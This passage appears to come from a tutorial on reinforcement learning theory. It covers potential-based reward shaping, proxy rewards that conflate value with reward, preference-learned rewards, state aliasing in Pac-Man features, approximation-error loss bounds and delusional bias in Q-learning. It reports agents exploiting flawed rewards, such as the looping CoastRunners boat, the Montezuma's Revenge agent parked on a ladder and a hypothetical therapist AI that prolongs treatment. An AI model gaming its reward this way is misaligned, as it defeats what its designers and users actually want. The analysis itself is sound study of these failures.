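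Klassen also gives an undiscounted example based on the bicycle. Each move earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forward then earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so going back and forth gains 1 each time. If the 3 comes instead from potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the route, a move back also loses the 3 that a move forward gained, so it earns −4. Going back and forth then earns −2, the same as before the designer added anything.

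Subgoals can have potentials too. In one of the 1999 paper's test problems, as Klassen presents it, an agent has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a final square. The potential depends on the number of flags collected so far, which is part of the state, so the agent gets credit for picking up a flag but can't earn it again by walking back over the same spot.

### What the theorem leaves open

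By the theorem, shaping of this form doesn't change which policy is best under the designer's original reward. If that reward favors the wrong policy, so does the shaped reward. In OpenAI's account of CoastRunners, the points for the targets were the game's score, and there was no separate reward for finishing to which the researchers had added them. Adding a potential-based reward to that score wouldn't have changed the best policy, so the boat would have stayed in the lagoon. People nonetheless sometimes describe CoastRunners as a shaping failure. DeepMind (2020), for example, calls the points a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy.

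Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that a shaping reward that isn't a difference of potentials can make a worse policy optimal, and a designer needs to know more about the environment to rule this out. Such a reward can still be harmless in a particular case, as the checkpoint reward of 1 was at γ = 0.9.

The cancellation requires the agent to use the same γ as the shaping formula. If an episode ends in a state whose potential isn't 0, a leftover term rewards or penalizes the agent for ending there, and discounting makes the size of that term depend on when the agent arrives. Without discounting, the version of the theorem in Klassen's slides assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state.

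Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, writes that no cycle of states gives a net benefit from the shaping. This is exactly right without discounting, but with discounting and negative potentials, a lap can earn a small positive amount. If the checkpoint had a potential of −5 and its neighbour −6, each lap would earn 0.4875. The agent would still have no reason to prefer the loop, because every other plan would also gain 5 in total from the shaping.

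Wiewiora's main result concerns two Q-learners that go through the same experiences. One receives the shaping reward. The other doesn't, but its initial estimates are higher by Φ(s) in every state s. Wiewiora proves that the two make identical corrections at every step and, under the usual ways of choosing actions, behave identically. So a designer with a rough idea of which states are promising can build that idea into the initial estimates and leave the reward alone. Experience will correct the guess if it is wrong, whereas a guess written directly into the reward becomes part of what the learner tries to maximise.

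A bad potential can still waste a lot of time. Wiewiora points out that a learner whose initial Q-values are too low may take exponentially long, in the number of states and actions, to find the goal. A good potential makes learning easier. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that a good potential allows a much lower discount factor, and describes work on physical hardware that used a discount factor of zero. In the ideal case, where Φ(s) is the true value of each state, the best action has an expected shaped reward of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so the learner needs to look only one step ahead. If the potential is too inaccurate, the discount factor has to be raised again. Taylor, Harutyunyan and Bowling point out a more basic limitation, that somebody must first supply a well-defined potential function.

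Both proofs concern Q-values stored separately for each state. A learner with features has to fit Q(s, a) − Φ(s) instead of Q(s, a). An exact fit remains possible if its features can express Φ, but otherwise they may be unable to represent the shaped Q-values even though they could represent the original ones. Wiewiora suggests that shaping might still help an agent with a restricted description of the state, but leaves the analysis to future work.

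### A value written into the reward

The checkpoint reward is an example of a more general mistake, which is treating a means as an end. Being at the checkpoint has a high value, meaning a high expected return from there on, because it leads to the finish. The designer turned some of that value into a reward for being there. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) shows that in some environments an agent can tolerate very little of this confusion.

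The example has three states. The agent can move or stay, and it earns a reward for each step it spends in a state.

| State | True reward | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Reaches the terminal goal | Remains |
| Terminal goal | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

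The designer wants the terminal goal for its own sake, and M is large. To reach it, the agent has to pass through the instrumental goal, which is slightly unpleasant. Since ε is small, the agent usually waits a long time in the common state before it gets another chance.

Marklund and colleagues score a policy by its long-run average reward per step, without discounting. Let M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves spends 100 steps in the common state on average, then one at each goal. It earns −1 + 100 = 99 in a cycle of 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, the best possible score. The worst possible score is −1 per step, which an agent gets by going to the instrumental goal and staying there.

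If only the reward on the instrumental goal changes, from −1 to x, then staying on that goal earns x per step, while always moving earns (x + 100)/102 per step.

| Proxy reward x | Staying | Always moving | Best policy for the proxy | Its true average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (correct) | −1 | 0.97 | Always move | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.985 | Always move | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.990 | Stay | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.03 | Stay | −1 |

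The switch comes at x = 100/101, or about 0.99. Rewarding the instrumental goal with one hundredth of the terminal goal's reward changes the agent's policy from the best possible to the worst.

The paper's illustration, shown in the last row of the table, puts a reward of M/20 on the instrumental goal. That reward is harmful only if ε is below 1/19. At ε = 1/15, the value in the paper's diagram of the example, a cycle takes 17 steps on average and the threshold is M/16, so a reward of M/20 would be harmless.

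A discounted Q-learner can also get stuck at the instrumental goal, again if it is far-sighted enough. With x = 5 and γ = 0.99, staying there is worth 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500, while always moving from the same state is worth about 203. With γ = 0.95, staying is worth 100 and moving 117, so the agent moves on and collects the 100 points.

### How much confusion is too much

To measure the confusion, the paper writes the proxy reward as a mixture of the true reward r and the value V:

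proxy = (1 − β)·r + β·V

Multiplying the proxy by a positive number or adding a constant to it makes no difference. V is each state's value under the best policy, measured relative to the average reward because an undiscounted total over an endless task would otherwise be infinite. The degree of conflation, β, is above 0 and at most 1.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, and the common state's value set to 0, the numbers are:

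| State | True reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.06 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.03 |

The instrumental goal has the lowest reward of the three states, but its value is nearly as high as the terminal goal's because it is one step away. Giving value a small weight β in the proxy therefore greatly increases the instrumental goal's proxy reward. At β = 0.03, that reward is 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97.06 = 1.94 per step, compared with 1.00 per step for always moving. The proxy starts to produce the worst policy at a β of about 0.02, when it is still 98% true reward.

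For large M and small ε, the threshold for β is roughly ε + 1/M. The mixture assigns about −1 + βM to the instrumental goal, which must exceed the roughly εM per step that the agent gets by cycling.

For any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the optimal policy for the proxy has a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof of this formal theorem assumes ε < β/3 and M > 9/β². At β = 0.1, that means ε below 1/30 and M above 900. These conditions are stricter than necessary, since M = 100 was enough at β = 0.03.

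For any degree of confusion β, the theorem gives an environment that is sensitive to it. But in any fixed environment, a small enough β does no harm, just as a step penalty of −6 did no harm at the fork. So a slightly wrong reward may be harmless, but you can't tell from the size of the error alone.

Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make an environment this sensitive. The agent can't often visit some states with a high reward, and it can often visit some states that have a high value but a reward well below average. Setting ε = 1 shows how much the first property matters, because the agent then leaves the common state immediately. A cycle then takes three steps, and the reward on the instrumental goal would have to exceed 50 to hold the agent there. Even a proxy made entirely of value wouldn't be enough, because staying would earn 33 per step and moving would earn 33.3. The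 theorem covers only the three-state example, and the paper leaves a general version for later work.

The same values do no harm when used as potentials. Without discounting, a move would add the difference between the two states' values to the reward, and staying put would add 0. The amounts added around the cycle are 97.06, 1.97 and −99.03, which sum to zero. The agent still earns −1 per step for staying at the instrumental goal and 0.97 for always moving, so it moves.

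### Learning the reward from human choices

OpenAI suggested human feedback as one remedy for the CoastRunners problem, and thought a very small amount might have stopped the boat from circling. That seems plausible, since a person could easily see that a boat circling on fire was doing badly. But a reward inferred from people's choices can contain the same confusion of value and reward, even if nobody intends to reward intermediate steps.

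The usual way to learn a reward function from people's preferences is to show them two short clips of behaviour and ask which they prefer. A program then looks for a reward function that fits the answers, assuming that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), illustrates a problem with this assumption using a robot on a grid with a treasure in the top right corner. The robot gets a reward only for reaching the corner. Two clips that both stop short of the treasure therefore have the same total reward, but people are likely to prefer the one in which the robot gets closer. The program can fit this choice only by giving a reward to squares near the treasure.

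In Marklund and colleagues' model, a person scores a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends. The probability of choosing a clip is 1/(1 + e^(−lead)), where the lead is its score minus the other clip's score. Suppose each clip shows a single move and both start in the same state. The starting state's reward is the same in both and cancels, so the person's choice depends only on the values of the two end states. The fitting program has no term for value, so it assigns the whole difference to reward. With unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is the maximum degree of conflation (β = 1).

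In the three-state example, a person would compare a clip that reaches the instrumental goal with one that remains in the common state. The first clip's value is 97.06 higher, so the person would virtually always choose it. The learned reward per step would then be 97.06 higher at the instrumental goal than in the common state, although the true reward is 1 lower. An agent trained on this learned reward would earn 97.06 per step by staying at the instrumental goal and 1.92 by always moving. The paper proves that this happens for every ε between 0 and 1 if M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is only 1.01 at ε = 0.01.

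These assumptions are strong, because people don't know the exact value of each state and real clips last longer than one move. Longer clips give a blend of reward and value instead of pure value. Marklund and colleagues concede that their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in practice, but they expect anticipated rewards to heavily influence learned reward functions.

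Marklund and colleagues' best practical example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to use a ladder to get to a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play it with a learned reward function, and the agent climbed to the top rung of the ladder and stayed there. Both properties seem to be present, since reaching the top rung is easy to repeat and completing the level ends the game. The evidence that the learned reward included value is a video in which, according to Marklund and colleagues, the reward is high as the agent moves up the ladder. This fits the explanation, but nobody measured how much of the learned reward was value.

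In Private Eye, another of the games, the agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped at the suspect and missed. The learned reward function seemed to reward it for almost catching the suspect, so the paper treats this as a different cause of getting stuck near a goal.

The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In a common treatment, the patient practices resisting a compulsion, perhaps for a minute at first and then for longer. A reward function learned from therapists' transcripts might reward each short success. A cured patient stops coming and generates no more reward, so the best policy under this proxy might be to repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely. The provider would presumably notice and fix this, but the same problem could arise with another intermediate step.

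One remedy is to include the value of a clip's final state, which the fitting program leaves out. Van Roy describes a method that scores each clip by its rewards plus this value, and learns both functions from people's choices. A preference for moving towards the treasure can then raise the value of the nearby squares without raising their reward. Another possibility is to learn how much worse each action is than the best one available, and use that as the reward. It is 0 for the best action and negative for the rest, so the optimal policy stays the same. But Marklund and colleagues report that when Knox and colleagues tried this in 2024 with learned approximations, the agents did poorly in a set of tasks with definite endings.

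## Features that treat different states as the same

A learner with a good reward function can still behave badly if its features are the same in two situations that need different actions. This is called state aliasing, and it can happen in Pac-Man because ghosts aren't always dangerous.

### Two kinds of ghost

The Berkeley course gives its students a version of the game with rules that DeNero and Klein wrote in *pacman.py*. Eating a capsule makes every ghost scared for 40 moves. If Pac-Man runs into a scared ghost, he gains 200 points and the ghost goes back to its starting square. If he runs into a normal ghost, he loses 500 points and the game.

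The course also supplies features for approximate Q-learning, which DeNero and Klein call "simple features for a basic reflex Pacman" in *featureExtractors.py*. One feature counts the ghosts within a step of the square Pac-Man is about to enter. The code computes this from the ghosts' positions and never checks the timer that records whether a ghost is scared. Another feature marks moves that eat a dot, but the code omits it whenever any ghost, scared or not, is within a step of that square. The other two features are a constant and the distance to the nearest dot. A move towards a scared ghost and the same move towards a normal one therefore have identical feature values.

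Some simplified numbers show the effect. Suppose Pac-Man is beside a ghost and can advance or retreat. Advancing is worth +200 if the ghost is scared and −500 if it isn't, and retreating is worth 0 either way. (Real Q-values would include the rest of the game.) The features allow only one estimate for advancing, and the single number with the least squared error is the average. If a fraction p of the ghosts he meets are scared, then

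estimate for advancing = 200p − 500(1 − p) = 700p − 500

| Ghosts that are scared | Estimate for advancing | Greedy choice | Average points | Average if the features told ghosts apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +60 | Always advance | 60 | 160 |
| 60% | −80 | Always retreat | 0 | 120 |

When p is above 5/7, or about 71%, Pac-Man walks into dangerous ghosts, and when it is below, he runs away from ghosts he could eat. In the real game, ghosts are scared only after he eats a capsule, so a learner with these features probably meets mostly dangerous ghosts and learns to run from all of them.

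More training won't separate the two cases. Once the estimate is 60, each scared ghost gives an update error of +140 and each normal one an error of −560. These errors cancel on average, since 0.8 × 140 and 0.2 × 560 are both 112, so the weight fluctuates around 60.

The greedy policy is also the best one these features allow. Pac-Man has to treat both ghosts alike, and always advancing does better than always retreating in the first row and worse in the second. To do better overall, he needs another feature. The game code provides each ghost's timer, so a student could count scared and normal ghosts separately. Weights of 200 and −500 would then fit exactly.

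Features that distinguish every state may still not be enough for the learner to choose good actions. Another feature set in DeNero and Klein's file, for states given as grid coordinates, has one feature for each position, some for the coordinates, and one for each action. The linear Q-function is then a number for the position plus a number for the action. The position's number is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action has the highest Q-value, and the learner prefers the same direction everywhere on the grid. For the preferred action to vary, some features have to depend on the state and the action together, as the ghost count does.

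### The fit depends on the policy

The share of scared ghosts depends partly on how Pac-Man plays. When he eats a scared ghost, it returns to its starting square and is dangerous again. A Pac-Man who always advances on ghosts therefore leaves a smaller share of them scared than one who always retreats.

Suppose 60% of the ghosts he meets are scared if he always advances, and 80% if he always retreats. While he advances, the estimate for advancing falls towards −80, so the greedy policy switches to retreating. While he retreats, his occasional exploratory advances raise that estimate towards +60, so the policy switches back. Neither policy is the greedy choice under the estimate it produces.

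If the percentages were reversed, each policy would produce the estimate that sustains it. A Pac-Man who started out advancing would keep an estimate of +60 and keep advancing, and one who started out retreating would keep an estimate of −80 and keep retreating. The retreating Pac-Man would earn 0 per ghost instead of 60, but nothing in its own fit would lead it to change.

A table doesn't have this problem because each state has its own entry. The number of visits to one state therefore doesn't change the value the learner should converge to for another.

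### How small an error can do harm

In the ghost example, the estimates are wrong by hundreds of points. A much smaller error can also ruin a policy if the agent repeats the mistake many times.

Suppose an environment has a single state, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between action a, which gives a reward of 1, and action b, which gives 0. With γ = 0.99, always choosing a has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The Q-value of b is 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.

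Now let the estimates be 99.4 for a and 99.6 for b. Both are within 0.6 of the correct value, but the greedy policy always chooses b and earns 0 instead of 100.

The Q-values differ by only 1 because they count the loss from choosing b just once. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) criticises the difference between two actions' Q-values for this reason, as a poor measure of the difference between two policies. The full loss is the sum of the one-step losses along the path that the faulty policy takes. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) proves this identity for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The discounted version here gives 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

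There is a limit to the damage. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, derive it by extending a result of Bertsekas to Q-learning. Suppose every estimate Q̂ is within ε of the correct Q-value. In some state s, let a be the best action and b the greedy choice. The estimate for b must be at least as high as the estimate for a, so

Q(s, b) ≥ Q̂(s, b) − ε ≥ Q̂(s, a) − ε ≥ Q(s, a) − 2ε

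One greedy choice therefore costs at most 2ε if the agent acts optimally afterwards. But the agent carries on with the same faulty estimates, so it may lose more in the next state. Let L be the largest loss from any starting state. It consists of at most 2ε now and at most L later, discounted by one step:

L ≤ 2ε + γL

L ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)

For the one-state example, the bound is 1.2/0.01 = 120, and the actual loss is 100. The loss could reach the bound exactly if the reward for a were 1.2. The Q-values would then be 120 for a and 118.8 for b, so an estimate of 119.4 for both actions would be within 0.6 of both true values. An agent that broke the tie in favour of b would lose 120.

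Singh and Yee offer the bound as reassurance that small errors can't cause arbitrarily bad performance. They interpret it to mean that the agent loses at most about twice the approximation error per step. This is reassuring when the discount factor is moderate, but at γ = 0.99 the total loss can be 200 times the error.

The bound is also hard to use because calculating ε requires the correct Q-values. Singh and Yee suggest using the largest expected update error, δ, instead, since ε can't be more than δ/(1 − γ). In the one-state example, the target for b is 0.99 × 99.6 = 98.6, so the update error is about −1. This limits ε to about 100 and the loss to about 20,000, although the largest possible loss in this task is 100.

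If the learner used a table, the same update error would soon correct the mistake. With a learning rate of 0.5, one update would lower the estimate for b to 99.1, below the estimate for a. But if the features are too coarse to represent the correct values, an error of this size may be permanent.

A lower discount factor shrinks the bound, but it can also make complete failure look like a small loss. Suppose the only reward is 10 points for reaching a goal ten moves away. With γ = 0.5, the goal is worth 10 × 0.5⁹, or about 0.02, at the start, so a policy that never gets there loses only about 0.02. Singh and Yee warn that designers have to choose rewards and discount factors with this in mind.

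The harm from an error also depends on how often the agent can repeat it. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent with an endless supply of cake. Eating some gives a reward of 1, but half the time it also moves the agent permanently into a bad state. In this example, abstaining is worth 0 and eating once is worth −ε. An estimate that is wrong by ε can then make the agent eat every time, which is the worst policy.

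With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the worst policy has a value of −0.1/(1 − 0.45) = −0.18. This isn't much worse than the best policy, because the agent eats only twice on average before it reaches the bad state, where it no longer has a choice, whereas in the one-state example it can keep making the mistake forever.

### The action gap

The first step of Singh and Yee's proof shows that if every estimate is within ε of the true Q-value, the greedy policy can choose a wrong action only where the action gap, the difference between the best and second-best Q-values, is 2ε or less. The gap in the one-state example is 1, so errors below 0.5 would not have reduced the policy's reward, but errors of 0.6 made it lose all of it.

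*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes a trade-off in which a larger gap makes the learner less likely to confuse the wrong action with the right one, but makes the mistake worse when it happens. When the gap is small, a single mistake does little harm, but as the one-state example shows, small losses can still add up.

*Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) uses the gap to explain why agents often do better in practice than the worst-case bound suggests. Farahmand writes that many practitioners had seen agents perform almost optimally with value estimates that were still far from correct. The paper proves that the expected loss is at most proportional to ε^(1+ζ), where ζ ≥ 0 describes how rare small gaps are.

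For example, suppose the share of states with a gap below 2ε is proportional to ε, which corresponds to ζ = 1. The greedy policy can go wrong only in those states, and each mistake loses at most 2ε at that step. The average loss per step is then at most proportional to ε², so halving the error quarters this bound. When ζ = 0, the theorem doesn't improve on the ordinary bound, and one state with a small gap can ruin a policy if the agent spends all its time there.

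Even very inaccurate estimates do no harm where they rank the actions correctly. In the ghost example with 80% scared ghosts, the estimate of +60 is wrong by 140 for scared ghosts, but Pac-Man still correctly advances on them. All the harm comes from the other 20% of ghosts, for which the estimate has the wrong sign.

Because only the ranking of actions matters, Klein and Abbeel suggest starting from the learned weights and nudging each one up and down to see whether the policy improves. This takes many trial games. It also wouldn't have helped Pac-Man with the ghosts, because no weights on those features can rank the actions correctly for both kinds of ghost.

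Bellemare and colleagues try to widen the gap instead. When an action leaves the agent in the same state, their modified learning target assumes that the agent will take that action again. In the one-state example, the value of b would then satisfy Q(b) = 0 + 0.99 × Q(b), which gives 0. The gap grows from 1 to 100, and both estimates could be wrong by almost 50 without changing the decision. They prove that the new target doesn't change which policy is optimal.

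One test of this used Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated bicycle, with Q-values stored on a coarse grid. The grid had ten points for each of the six measurements describing the bicycle, or a million points in all, and values between grid points were interpolated. One grid cell covered 36 degrees of the angle to the goal, while a single time step usually changed that angle by less than 0.18 degrees. The bicycle could therefore ride for hundreds of steps inside one cell.

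Early policies learned with the standard target made the bicycle circle the goal forever, but with the new target it soon reached the goal. In the original experiments, a badly designed reward caused the circling, but here changing the learning target was enough to stop it. The standard target also produced better policies after more rounds of computation, so the coarse grid wasn't the whole cause either.

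A wider gap helps only if the right action has the highest estimate. *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022) analyses a related method and finds that widening the gap worsens the bound on the loss unless the greedy policy is optimal throughout training. If b has the higher estimate by mistake, a wider gap makes the mistake harder to undo.

### One value for a whole group of states

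The simplest coarse features sort the states into groups and store one value for each group, which is called state aggregation. In the ghost example, the learner had one group for both kinds of ghost and made the best choice that the grouping allowed. *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation* (Van Roy, 2006) shows that a learner can also do far worse than the best its grouping allows.

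A simplified version of Van Roy's example has 20 states in two groups of ten, and γ = 0.9. The agent is given the rewards and where each action leads, but it stores only one value per group.

| State | Reward | What happens next | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine states in group A | −2 | Moves to A's home state | −2 |
| A's home state | 0 | Stays there forever | 0 |
| Nine states in group B | +2 | Moves to B's home state | +2 |
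| B's home state | 0 or −10 | Agent moves to A's home state for 0, or stays for −10 | 0 |

The agent has a choice only in B's home state, where it should leave. The best single values for the two groups are −1 and +1, and each is within 1 of the true value of every state in its group. With those values, leaving is worth 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 and staying is worth −10 + 0.9 × 1 = −9.1, so the agent would leave.

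But the agent doesn't find those values. It has to compute each group's value from its own estimates, as a Q-learner does. If all ten states count equally, the average reward in group A is −1.8 and every state in it leads to group A again. The fitted value satisfies

V(A) = −1.8 + 0.9 × V(A)

which gives −18. In reality the agent loses 2 points once and then sits in the home state for nothing, but in the fit the loss repeats forever. The same effect inflates group B. If the agent stays in B's home state, the average reward there is (9 × 2 − 10)/10 = 0.8, so V(B) = 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8.

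With these values, leaving B's home state is worth 0.9 × (−18) = −16.2 and staying is worth −10 + 0.9 × 8 = −2.8. The agent therefore stays and loses 10 points at every step, for a total of 100.

Van Roy's general bound for this kind of fit has two parts. The fitted values can be wrong by up to 2/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the grouping allows. Acting greedily on them can then multiply the error by another 2γ/(1 − γ), which is Singh and Yee's bound for state values. Together these give

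loss ≤ 4γ/(1 − γ)² × (smallest possible error)

The limit on the loss here is 360. Van Roy proves that some tasks have losses as close to the limit as you like. In this example, larger groups and a penalty of just under 36 for staying would bring the loss close to 360.

The fit improves dramatically if each state counts in proportion to how often the greedy policy visits it. The agent passes through the −2 and +2 states rarely and spends nearly all its time in a home state. Both fitted values are then close to 0, so leaving is worth about 0 and staying about −10, and the agent leaves. (Van Roy's full version includes a small chance of a random jump, so that the agent keeps visiting every state.)

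With this weighting, the average loss, multiplied by 1 − γ to put it on a per-step scale, is at most 2γ times the smallest possible error. At γ = 0.99 this factor is 1.98, compared with 396 for fixed weights. The first figure is for an average over the states the policy visits and the second is for the worst state, but the difference between these measures disappears as γ approaches 1.

The weights now depend on the policy, and the policy depends on the fit. Van Roy notes that this is circular and that a consistent solution may not exist, as with the Pac-Man that keeps switching between advancing and retreating. Adding some random exploration is one way to ensure that a solution exists, but Van Roy knew of no algorithm guaranteed to find one. Temporal-difference learning, in which an agent corrects its estimates as it goes along, can apply roughly these weights automatically, because it updates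 most often in the states it visits most. If such a learner converges, the better bound applies.

### What more features cost

Most linear Q-functions give different states different values but can't match all the correct ones, as when one feature had to fit 1, 4 and 9. Such a model is called misspecified. Even if the best weights give values within ε of every correct one, a learner may not find a nearly optimal policy, because those weights are hard to find from a limited number of trials.

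*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) begins with a single decision among very many actions. Each action has d features, and some set of weights on these features predicts every action's reward to within ε. The learner can try any action and see its exact reward.

A learner can always find an action within about 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best by trying only a few well-chosen actions and fitting the weights by least squares. With d = 1,000 features, it can get within about 91ε by trying fewer than 8,000 actions, even if there are trillions to choose from. But for some sets of features, getting within 2ε would take about 18 trillion trials on average.

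The hard cases rely on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In d dimensions, the number of unit vectors that can all be nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with d. Suppose each action has one of these vectors as its features, and one action has a reward of 1 while the others have a reward of 0. If the weights equal the rewarding action's features, the prediction is exactly 1 for that action and close to 0 for every other. This works whichever action has the reward, so knowing that the features fit doesn't help the learner find it, and the learner has to try the actions one by one.

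Ordinary prediction doesn't have this problem. Lattimore and colleagues note that if we judge a model by its average squared error on the kind of data it trained on, the misspecification adds only about ε² to the error, without a factor for the number of features. A few badly wrong predictions hardly affect an average, but they matter much more to a learner that picks the action with the highest prediction, because it is likely to pick an action whose value it greatly overestimates.

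"Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model" proves that a reinforcement learner with d features and discount factor γ can find a policy whose loss is at most of order ε√d/(1 − γ)², if the features can approximate the Q-values of every policy to within ε and the learner can sample from any state. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz believe that the squared factor of 1/(1 − γ) is unavoidable. Singh and Yee's bound has only a single factor, but it assumes estimates that are already within ε of the optimal Q-values.

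Adding features can therefore loosen the bound, but a designer usually adds a feature because it reduces ε, which tightens the bound. Doubling the number of features multiplies the bound by √2 if ε stays the same, so the bound still improves if ε falls by more than about 29%. A feature that separates scared ghosts from normal ones would easily reduce ε enough to improve the bound.

The number of features matters less if only a few are relevant. Du, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation*, study tasks that last H steps, where a small number k of the d features is enough to predict the optimal Q-values to within ε. Their algorithm finds a policy whose loss is at most about 2Hε, with no factor of √d. This matches Singh and Yee's bound if you replace 1/(1 − γ) with H. Irrelevant features still increase the number of trials the learner needs,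 but that number grows only as a power of d when k is fixed.

Du and colleagues show why learning the last step first and working backwards fails. Even with one feature, estimating the reward of every action with an error below 2ε requires trying at least 90% of them. A learner that can't try that many may double its error at every step back, so after ten steps the error could be 1,024ε. Their algorithm instead keeps a list of candidate weights for each step. It repeatedly tests the most optimistic candidates and discards those whose predictions don't match what happens.

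They also prove that a loss proportional to H is close to the best possible. In their first example, the agent makes H choices between two actions, and at each step one action gives a reward of ε and the other gives none. The single feature equals ε times the number of steps remaining after the current one. It is within ε of every Q-value, whichever actions are rewarded, but is the same for both actions. An agent that relied on the feature alone would have to guess and lose Hε/2 on average.

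In that example, the agent could learn the right actions by trying them. The harder version divides the task into blocks of C steps and gives a reward of ε in each block for only one sequence of choices. A single feature still predicts every Q-value to within a small error, but it doesn't indicate which sequence earns the reward. With C = 20, each block has about a million possible sequences, and the agent can find the rewarded one only by trying them.

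## When the features suffice and the learned policy is still poor

In the last example, the agent fails because it can't try enough sequences of actions. Q-learning can also fail when the reward is correct, the features allow a good policy, and the agent has tried every action many times. It then fails because of how it updates its estimates.

### A value that no policy can collect

*Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) gives an example with four states in a row and no discounting. The agent starts in state 1, and in each state it can stop or go on to the next. Going on from state 4 ends the task with a reward of 2. Stopping ends the task with no reward, except in state 1, where it gives 0.3 and has a 10% chance of moving the agent to state 4 instead.

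Always going on would earn 2. But the learner has only two weights, and its features give these estimates:

| State | Stop | Go on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | w₂ | 0.8w₁ |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8w₁ |
| 3 | 0 | −w₁ |
| 4 | w₂ | −w₁ |

The greedy policy goes on from state 2 only if w₁ is positive, and from state 3 only if w₁ is negative. No weights make it do both, so it cannot earn a return of 2. The best policy the features allow stops in state 1 and goes on from state 4 if the agent lands there. This policy earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5, and the weights −2 and 0.5 produce it.

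Q-learning moves away from those weights. The target for going on from state 2 is the highest estimate in state 3, which is 2. The current estimate is 0.8 × (−2) = −1.6, so the error is 3.6 and the correction raises w₁. But the estimate in state 3 was 2 only because w₁ was so low, so raising w₁ also lowers the target.

You can work out where the weights settle. Suppose the agent chooses each action half the time. In 2,000 episodes it will, on average, stop in state 1 1,000 times and go on from states 1, 2 and 3 1,000, 500 and 250 times. It reaches state 4 350 times, including 100 jumps from state 1, and half of those times it goes on. The weights settle where the corrections (visits × feature × error) add up to zero:

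1,000 × (0.3 + 0.1w₂ − w₂) − 175w₂ = 0

1,000 × 0.8 × (0 − 0.8w₁) + 500 × 0.8 × (−w₁ − 0.8w₁) − 250 × (w₂ + w₁) − 175 × (2 + w₁) = 0

Lu and colleagues report the solution w₂ = 0.279 and w₁ = −0.235. In state 4, the estimated value is 0.279 for stopping and 0.235 for continuing, so the agent stops and gives up 2 points. Its return is 0.3.

Without the update for going on from state 2, which is the second term of the second equation, the weights settle at about −0.43 and 0.29, the agent goes on from state 4, and the return is 0.5. The features and data are the same as before, so omitting this update accounts for the whole loss in return.

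Lu and colleagues call the fault delusional bias. It occurs when a learner computes a target from a combination of actions that no policy it can represent would take. The maximum in the Q-learning target picks the action with the highest estimated value in each next state separately, without checking whether any single set of weights would produce all those choices. Delusional bias is different from Q-learning's better-known overestimation, which comes from taking the maximum of noisy estimates.

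The order of training can make the delusion worse. Suppose the learner trains on state 4 until the fit is perfect, then on states 3, 2 and 1 in turn. After states 4 and 3, w₁ is −2. Training on state 2 raises w₁ to 2.5 to match the target of 2 for going on from that state, and training on state 1 leaves it there. The learned Q-values then predict a return of 2, but the agent goes on from states 1 and 2, stops in state 3, and gets nothing.

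Training error is a poor guide to the quality of the policy here too. Computed over the same visits and average targets, the mean squared update error of the weights −2 and 0.5 is about 13 times that of the weights Q-learning settles on, but their policy earns more.

### Keeping track of compatible choices

The paper's remedy is to store several values for each action, each with the set of weights that would justify it. In the example, going on from state 3 is worth 2 for weights that also make the agent go on from state 4, and 0 for all other weights. Going on from state 2 is worth 2 only if w₁ is also negative. Going on from state 1 can be worth 2 only if the agent then goes on from state 2, which requires a positive w₁. No weights meet both conditions, so the algorithm deletes that value, and the best remaining value in state 1 is 0.5, for stopping.

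Lu and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the best policy the features allow when each such value has its own table entry. In the four-state example, they fitted a separate pair of weights to each of the eight sets of compatible choices. The best pair was about −2 and 0.5.

They also tested the method on small grids with random numbers as features. On a 4 × 4 grid with four features, the greedy policies from ordinary methods earned no reward in nine of ten trials. On a 5 × 5 grid with five features, they earned no reward in all ten. The new algorithm found policies close to the best possible on both grids.

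With linear features, the number of sets grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, and checking whether any weights satisfy a set of choices means solving a system of linear inequalities. For neural networks that check is NP-hard, so it can be too slow to use. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest approximations, such as keeping only the most promising sets or making the choices compatible within each batch of training data. The follow-up *ConQUR* (2020) addresses the problem in deep Q-learning.

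### Fitting true returns can fail as well

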